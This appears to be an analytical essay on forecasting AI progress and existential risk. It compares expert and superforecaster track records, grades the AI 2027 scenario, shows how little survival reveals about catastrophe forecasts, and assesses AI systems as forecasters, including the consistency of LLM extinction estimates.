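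These rules had an advantage in the tournament because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. A rule that always predicts no change will be right about nuclear war until one happens. It would also have missed the olympiad gold medal completely, so its good average score isn't a reason to use it for the questions people most want answered about AI.

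### Borrowing credibility from a track record

People often settle arguments about p(doom) by asking who has the better record. Véliz did this when she said superforecasters' much lower estimates were probably closer to the truth. Nearly ten years ago, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* suggested that milestones due within a decade would show how reliable individual experts were.

Short-range accuracy can help us choose between estimates of extinction risk only if accurate forecasters give different estimates from inaccurate ones, and in the tournament they didn't. The institute divided participants into four groups by short-range accuracy and compared their views on long-range risks. The correlations were all close to zero. Trusting only the best forecasters would have left much the same range of opinion.

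For now, this result means that neither side can cite the tournament's accuracy scores as support. Short-range skill may still be useful for long-range questions. The best forecasters may have better-founded views about 2100 but be evenly split between high and low estimates. The participants were also quite similar in accuracy, and a score based on 38 questions depends heavily on luck, so a real correlation would be harder to detect.

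The experts did better on the AI questions and also gave higher estimates of risk, but those questions tested beliefs about how fast AI would improve. Accurate forecasts of progress don't necessarily mean accurate forecasts of risk, because people who agree about the pace of AI can disagree about its dangers. In the 2026 LEAP survey, superforecasters expected AGI slightly earlier than the experts did and still gave lower probabilities of catastrophe.

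### The LEAP panel's forecasts for 2026

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within a few weeks of the survey closing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the level the median expert had forecast for the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the 2026 question will therefore resolve at 33% or more.

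A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's score of 33% meant it had solved five. When the question opened, the top four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. A model that typically solves 14% of such problems would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time. Since the question counts the best result among many models, luck may well have contributed. Even so, the question is about the best score, which later results cannot lower.

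The panel's forecast for METR's 80% time horizon comes due at the end of December 2026. The best measured horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so the experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours implied a doubling time of about seven months, close to METR's long-run trend. But a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, which METR added on 8 May, already had a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was above the public's forecast and 18 minutes below the experts' median, with nearly eight months left. Even if the best horizon doubled only every 196 days from there, it would reach about seven hours by the end of the year, though Mythos may have been ahead of the trend.

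There might be no reliable measurement to grade the panel against. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of only about one hour, so a model with an 80% horizon of several hours probably has a 50% horizon near or above 16 hours.

People who work on these measurements have also made forecasts that were wrong. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher judged that the forecasts she had made a month earlier for the end of 2026 were much too conservative. Extrapolating the trend up to 2025 had given a 50% time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by December 2026.

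The same forecasters can overestimate AI progress on one measure and underestimate it on another. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey that the website AI Digest ran about progress in 2025. Respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached only 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' revenues by a factor of about two.

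### Grading *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* scenario of April 2025 made many dated predictions, which can be graded as they come due. The people who wrote it have done most of the grading. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated the speed of real progress as a fraction of the scenario's speed. A grade of 100% means events are on schedule, and 50% means they are taking twice as long.

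A February 2026 assessment put progress at about 65% of the scenario's speed. In the scenario, AI takes over all coding around January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of that speed, this would take 32 months, until the end of 2027.

The grade depends on how one averages. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the 15 predictions into categories, so that the seven about computing power wouldn't dominate the result, and got between 58% and 66%. Counting the predictions separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Grouping seems reasonable, but the choice makes a difference of about a year, since the 21 months become 36 at 58% and 25 at 84%.

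The scenario's individual predictions varied in accuracy. It predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score rose only to 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the scenario's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the group's original published graph, which contained an error. Supporters and critics could therefore each cite the comparison that favours their view.

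Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note in July that the grade was now more like 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave a range of 70% to 90%. By then the group had dropped some older predictions, including those about mid-2025 test scores, where the scenario had done badly, and those about computing power in late 2025, where it had mostly done well. The group also recorded clear misses. China had not consolidated its AI projects, which the scenario had predicted would happen by mid-2026, and a survey measure of how much the public cares about AI had not moved.

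In August, the speed-up of research was one of the measures that lowered the grade. On 5 November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR was right, AI's speed-up of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

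Outsiders can't check this estimate properly. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion using data from OpenAI. He finds that the length of real research tasks that AI completes there with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than the scenario implies. Both claims could be true, because one is about the overall speed of progress at Anthropic and the other about messy everyday work at OpenAI. A scenario that mentions many quantities can be early on one and late on another, so whoever grades it has to decide which matter most.

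Grading by outsiders avoids one conflict of interest, but the outsiders still have to make that decision. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026), by an independent grader, judged three of the essay's major predictions on track, one clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two open and two too early to grade. The grader also published in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder to adjust the standard later to suit the result. The *AI 2027* group could easily do the same.

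### How little survival teaches

Forecasters can check their predictions of AI test scores against new results every few months. They can check forecasts of catastrophe only against the fact that none has happened so far, which is weak evidence of whether those forecasts are accurate.

Take the two groups from the 2023 debates, whose final forecasts Hadshar gives as 20% and 0.12% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. If there is no catastrophe, the likelihood ratio in favour of the sceptics is

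(1 − 0.0012) / (1 − 0.20) ≈ 1.25.

Someone who thought in 2023 that the two groups were equally likely to be right would, if humanity survived the next 77 years, be 56% confident that the sceptics were right. Shorter periods provide even less evidence. If the concerned group's risk is spread evenly over those years, survival until 2030 favours the sceptics by about 1.02 to 1.

More questions would help. Suppose the same two forecasters also gave probabilities of 20% and 0.12% to other, independent events, none of which happened. After *n* questions the ratio is about 1.25ⁿ, and it passes 100 to 1 at the 21st. By then, the forecaster who said 20% each time would have expected about four events.

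The forecasts of extinction in the 2022 tournament were closer together, at 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. On questions with these two forecasts, each "no" favours the lower one by only 0.9962/0.97, or 1.027 to 1, so reaching 100 to 1 takes about 173 of them. Even if the lower forecast is exactly right, there is about an even chance that at least one of 173 such events will happen. A single "yes" would favour the higher forecast by nearly 8 to 1, and cancelling it out would take about 78 more "no" answers.

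Far fewer questions than that are available. The whole tournament produced 38 answers in three years. Open Philanthropy commissioned an earlier set of 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus in 2019, and 69 had been answered by June 2023 (Prieto 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*). Most such questions are about ordinary progress, and questions about disasters tend to depend on each other, so 173 of them would amount to far fewer independent ones.

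Extinction would be evidence for the concerned group's 20% over 0.12% by a ratio of 167 to 1, but no one would survive to score the forecasts.

Questions with less extreme forecasts are far more informative. For example, the 2023 groups gave compulsory US testing of AI systems chances of 80% and 10%, so a "yes" would favour the first group by 8 to 1 and a "no" would favour the second by 4.5 to 1, though neither answer would change either group's median forecast of catastrophe. Another question from the tournament is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%, so a "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1 and a "no" would favour the superforecasters by about 1.09 to 1, though the experts' figure comes from only five people.

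### What revisions can reveal

Forecasters change their numbers long before the outcome is known, and one can test those changes without waiting for it. If *F* is a forecaster's probability now and *F*′ is their probability next month, coherence requires that

E(*F*′) = *F*,

where E is the average over everything the forecaster thinks they might learn in between. One sceptic in the 2023 debates used this rule to conclude that a forecast likely to rise later was already too low. You can expect to change your mind, but you can't expect to change it in a particular direction.

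A long run of small changes in one direction looks suspicious. If a forecaster goes from 10% to 50% in eight steps of five points, and at each step a fall of five points was as likely as a rise, the chance of eight rises in a row is 1 in 256. A jump from 10% to 50% on a single piece of news is much less surprising, because a coherent forecaster at 10% can have up to a 1 in 5 chance of ever reaching 50%.

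But a forecast can drift in one direction without being mistaken, because steps up and down needn't be equally likely. Someone forecasting whether an earthquake will happen by December should lower their probability a little after each week without one, and may do so for months. The small chance each week of a jump to 100% balances these small falls.

Metaculus's AGI forecast is the obvious series to test. Its median moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, as the RAND report recounts, but it didn't move steadily. It was around 2031 at the end of 2024, so it moved about two years later over the following year. The overall shift looks like a severe failure, with forecasters repeatedly too slow to accept what was coming, but the recent move to a later date doesn't fit that pattern.

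Medians are also awkward to test, because the rule applies to the probability of a fixed claim. If AGI has a constant 7% chance of arriving each year, the median is always about ten years away, so the median date becomes one year later for every year without AGI. A coherent forecaster could predict that drift. But the Metaculus median moved earlier, from 2070 to 2033, so the drift can't explain the move and makes it a little more striking.

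Applying the rule requires probabilities, so suppose that the forecasters of 2020 gave AGI by 2033 a 10% chance, which would fit a median of 2070. They now give it about 50%, and as the earlier example showed, a coherent forecaster could have given such a rise a chance of up to 1 in 5. Over the same period, their probability of AGI by 2070 might have risen from 50% to 90%, and they could have given that rise a chance of up to 5 in 9. Neither rise is unlikely enough to discredit the forecasts. Many of the current forecasters also joined after ChatGPT came out, and the rule doesn't apply to changes that come from new members disagreeing with old ones.

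Individual forecasters have also reversed direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks a number of them and shows that their dates generally moved earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in 2026. Only one forecaster moved to an earlier date during 2025, and everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The AI Futures Project noted in its April 2026 update that it had said it would update in both directions. The forecasters were mostly reacting to the same AI models, so their changes are closer to three independent observations than to dozens.

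In November the group revised its forecasts again, by much more. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. After METR's report on Anthropic, he and his colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi complained that many such revisions were overdue and asked what people had expected to read in a METR report from inside Anthropic.

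This applies the revision test to a single piece of news. If people could have guessed what the report would find, they should have revised their forecasts before it came out. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes some of the information they had. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But six weeks before the report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times. Anyone who believed that estimate had much less reason to be surprised by the report's figure of 2 times, though people who distrusted a company's claims about itself could reasonably have waited for METR's report before revising.

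## AI systems as repeatable forecasters

An AI forecaster is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that searches the news and returns a probability. Its operators can wipe its memory between runs, so it can repeat a forecast with nothing learned in between. People can hardly do this, because they remember their first answer. As Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* explains, operators can also give the system a snapshot of old data and see how different instructions would have changed its forecast of a past event.

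### Accuracy on ordinary questions

The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters on the ForecastBench test. Some of the test's questions come from prediction markets and others from databases of conflicts, economic statistics and share prices, according to Epoch AI. All concern events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so no model can have learned the answers in training. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 projection, based on the trend in scores, that AI would match superforecasters around late 2026. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI probably had matched them. De Neufville, who works with a company that builds AI forecasters, explains in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that "matched" here means the two were statistically indistinguishable.

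Metaculus compares a team of the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the people did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' scores:

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
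| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap between the teams was tiny compared with the variation between questions, but that doesn't prove the teams were equally good. Four of the ten professionals individually finished above every bot. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open contest, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The team comparison is better evidence, because the winner of a contest with hundreds of entrants has probably been lucky as well as skilled.

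### Run-to-run variation

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question about extinction or permanent disempowerment, word for word (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). He asked each model five times at each of its reasoning-length settings. The models couldn't search the web. The 3,330 requests cost about $35 in total.

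Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can give different probabilities on different runs. About 54% of the variation in single answers came from lasting differences between models or settings, and the other 46% came from differences between runs. Statisticians call the first share the reliability, *r*. Averaging *k* runs raises it to

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

which gives 85% for five runs and 92% for ten. Together with the spread of the models' averages, these figures imply that a single answer typically misses the model's own long-run average by about four percentage points. A model that averages 10% could easily give 6% on one run and 14% on the next.

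An operator can make an AI system's forecast as repeatable as they like by averaging enough runs of the same model on the same question wording. But the average only approaches the model's mean answer to that wording, including any systematic error.

Changing the reasoning setting made little difference to the central estimate, but the upper end of the models' 90% ranges was 2.7 percentage points higher at maximum effort than at medium. Kauk used only one English prompt, so his results don't show how sensitive the models are to wording. The obvious next experiment is to ask the models the AI Impacts question about losing control of AI, which raised the researchers' average answer by about three points.

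### Consistency between related forecasts

A forecaster can also be repeatable and still contradict itself. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested this with a forecaster built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They took 1,587 ForecastBench questions and generated related ones for each, which the forecaster answered separately. The related questions allowed three checks:

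- The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%.
- If exactly one of several outcomes must happen, their probabilities must add up to 100%.
- If one event implies another, it can't be more probable. For example, a candidate can't be more likely to win by at least 5% of the vote than by at least 1%.

The forecaster often failed these checks. Its squared error on the first check was 0.047. If this is the average squared gap between the sum and 100%, as the name suggests, the typical gap was about 22 percentage points, though a few very large gaps could account for much of the error. A forecaster with a gap that size might give an event 70% and its opposite 52%, which would leave it open to a Dutch book. De Neufville writes that AI forecasters now understand that probabilities add up to 100%, but a system can state the rule and still break it when it answers two questions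 in separate runs.

Some of the inconsistency was run-to-run variation. Averaging ten runs reduced combined violations of the first two rules by 42% and violations of the third by 53%. If independent random errors had caused all the violations, averaging should have removed at least two-thirds of them. The rest must come from the forecaster systematically treating related questions differently.

Removing the contradictions doesn't necessarily make the forecasts more accurate. When Yuan and colleagues had a language model reconcile the forecasts without special training for the task, it eliminated every contradiction, but the Brier score got 4% worse. They got better results by training a small model to compare the reasoning behind the related forecasts. This removed 82% to 90% of the inconsistency, depending on the measure, and improved the Brier score by 9%, from 0.152 to 0.138. Without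 access to the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%. So most of the gain in accuracy came from re-examining the evidence, not from adjusting two numbers until they add up to 100%.

### 241 models and one figure

The language models agreed about extinction far more closely than the researchers who answered the same question in 2023:

| | AI researchers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,321 | 241 |
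| Median | 5% | 10% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| Standard deviation, in points | 23.0 | 4.6 |

The comparison makes the models look slightly more consistent than they are, because each of their figures is an average of five runs, while each researcher answered once. By the same rough calculation as before, single answers from the models would have a standard deviation of about 5.8 points, still only a quarter of the researchers'. The models also largely agreed about the cause, choosing loss of control over AI from four options in 88% of their answers.

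This agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right, because developers train the models on much of the same text, including surveys of AI researchers and articles about p(doom). References to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources appeared in 18% of the models' explanations. Developers also often use similar methods to shape how models answer sensitive questions. Kauk concludes that the figure is unlikely to be an independent judgement.

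The models' figure of about 10% was twice the median of the 2023 survey and well below its mean, so they were not simply repeating the survey. Their figure may instead reflect a rough average of the whole debate, in which 10% is a common estimate. One could test this by training a model on text with all published estimates removed and checking whether it still gives about 10%.

Estimates from newer models vary even less. The standard deviation was 5.5 points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 among those released later, while the average estimate hardly changed. This could mean that newer models evaluate the evidence better, but they may also have more training data in common. More expensive models gave higher estimates. After adjustment for other differences, the typical estimate rose from 7.0% for a model costing $0.03 per million units of input text to 13.2% for one costing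 $16. Expensive models tend to be more capable, but their estimates are not necessarily more accurate. The choice of model can therefore almost double the estimated probability of extinction.

### When agreement marks an easy question

Agreement among AI forecasters can show only that a question is easy, even when it looks like a sign of accuracy. Ramdowar (2026), in *When AI Advisors Agree*, studied this in investment forecasting, using records from a platform he belongs to. Seven AI advisors all ran on Google's Gemini models but followed different investment approaches. They predicted the returns on 232 shares, currencies and other assets over about three months, and did this four times, giving 928 outcomes.

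The advisors' average forecast missed the actual return by 10.3 percentage points when they disagreed least and by 21.1 when they disagreed most. The error from predicting that no price would change rose almost identically, from 9.9 points to 21.2. The advisors mostly agreed about assets with steady prices, which anyone could forecast fairly well, so their agreement was not a good reason to trust them. Over all the assets, they did no better than the prediction of no change.

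Agreement about whether a price would rise or fall was also less useful than it seemed. When at least six of the seven advisors chose the same direction, their average forecast got the direction right 53% of the time, compared with 44% when they were more divided. But in the divided cases, the most common direction was right 54% of the time, so the advantage disappears if that direction is used there instead of the average's.

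This study concerns asset prices, not AI risk, and its seven advisors all use the same family of models. But an investigator can compare advice about asset prices with a simple rule and find that the advisors' agreement added nothing beyond it. Extinction forecasts can't be checked this way, so close agreement on a 10% probability could reflect good evidence, a shared habit or a common source.

The Metaculus results are some evidence that different bots share errors on ordinary questions. The team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Although the other 264 were presumably weaker, averaging should still have helped a lot if the bots' errors were independent and fell on both sides of the truth. With a plain average, the larger team would do worse only if the weaker bots' typical errors were more than five times as large as the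 best ten's. It is more plausible that many bots were wrong in the same direction.

Combining forecasts can still help when the forecasters are good. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, reports that 86% of the winning bots in an autumn 2025 tournament combined several forecasts.

### Forecasts about AI by AI

AI forecasters' good results on elections and share prices may not carry over to AI itself. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post from late 2026, the best AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress, as have the best human ones. In summer 2026, for example, the AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, which the post counts as a failure. As in the 2022 tournament, such failures may amount to one large mistake. They could also mean that starting from past frequencies and adjusting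 a little works badly for AI, though it works well elsewhere.

In principle, AI forecasters make it possible to separate the effects of priors from those of evidence. An experimenter could give the same system the same documents twice, telling it to start from a sceptic's prior the first time and a concerned person's the second, and measure how much of the disagreement remained. Current systems don't seem able to do this. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that a system instructed to adopt the view that AGI is close just raises its estimates on every question about AI, without working out what the view implies.

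About a year before the post, the institute had also found that AI systems were much worse at conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if a particular party wins an election. Chains of risk estimates and cruxes consist almost entirely of such questions. The institute is now testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Experimenters can replay a game from the same position many times and count how often each outcome occurs, or change one decision and see what difference it makes. They can then compare each forecast with a measured frequency, which they could never get for the real world of 2026. Sarma and colleagues regard it as an open question whether even AI forecasters that are well calibrated on short-range questions would be reliable on AGI timelines, and the same doubt applies to skill at forecasting the game.

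### The Automatic AI Risks Outlook

Tetlock is taking part in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project that uses AI systems to forecast the risks of AI. According to Harford, the systems estimate the chances of AI causing losses that range from a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of the world's population. In October 2026, he reported that they put the chance of AI killing about a tenth of humanity at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%. Harford doesn't name the systems or explain how the project combines their forecasts, and anyone trying to reproduce the numbers would need to know both.

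The AI forecasters' figure of "under 5%" for AI by 2050 is consistent with both the LEAP experts' median of 2% on a similar question and the superforecasters' 0.88%, so it doesn't show which group they are closer to, or whether their estimates are higher than both.

Probability forecasts for losses of increasing size can be put through the same kind of consistency check that the GPT-5.1 forecaster often failed. Any event that kills a tenth of humanity also kills at least a thousand people, so the larger loss can't be more probable. The probability also can't fall when the deadline moves later, and a catastrophe caused by AI can't be more probable than one from any cause. The figures Harford reports are compatible with the last two rules.

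Estimating the chance of the largest losses from smaller ones depends on how quickly disasters become rarer as they get bigger. Suppose AI accidents that kill at least a thousand people happen ten times a decade. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, which is 800,000 times that threshold. If disasters become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths, a disaster that large has about a 1 in 80,000 chance per decade. If their frequency only halves with each tenfold increase, the chance is about 15%. Records of accidents that kill a few thousand people could help estimate the rate of decline at that scale, but wouldn't show whether it stays the same up to 800 million.
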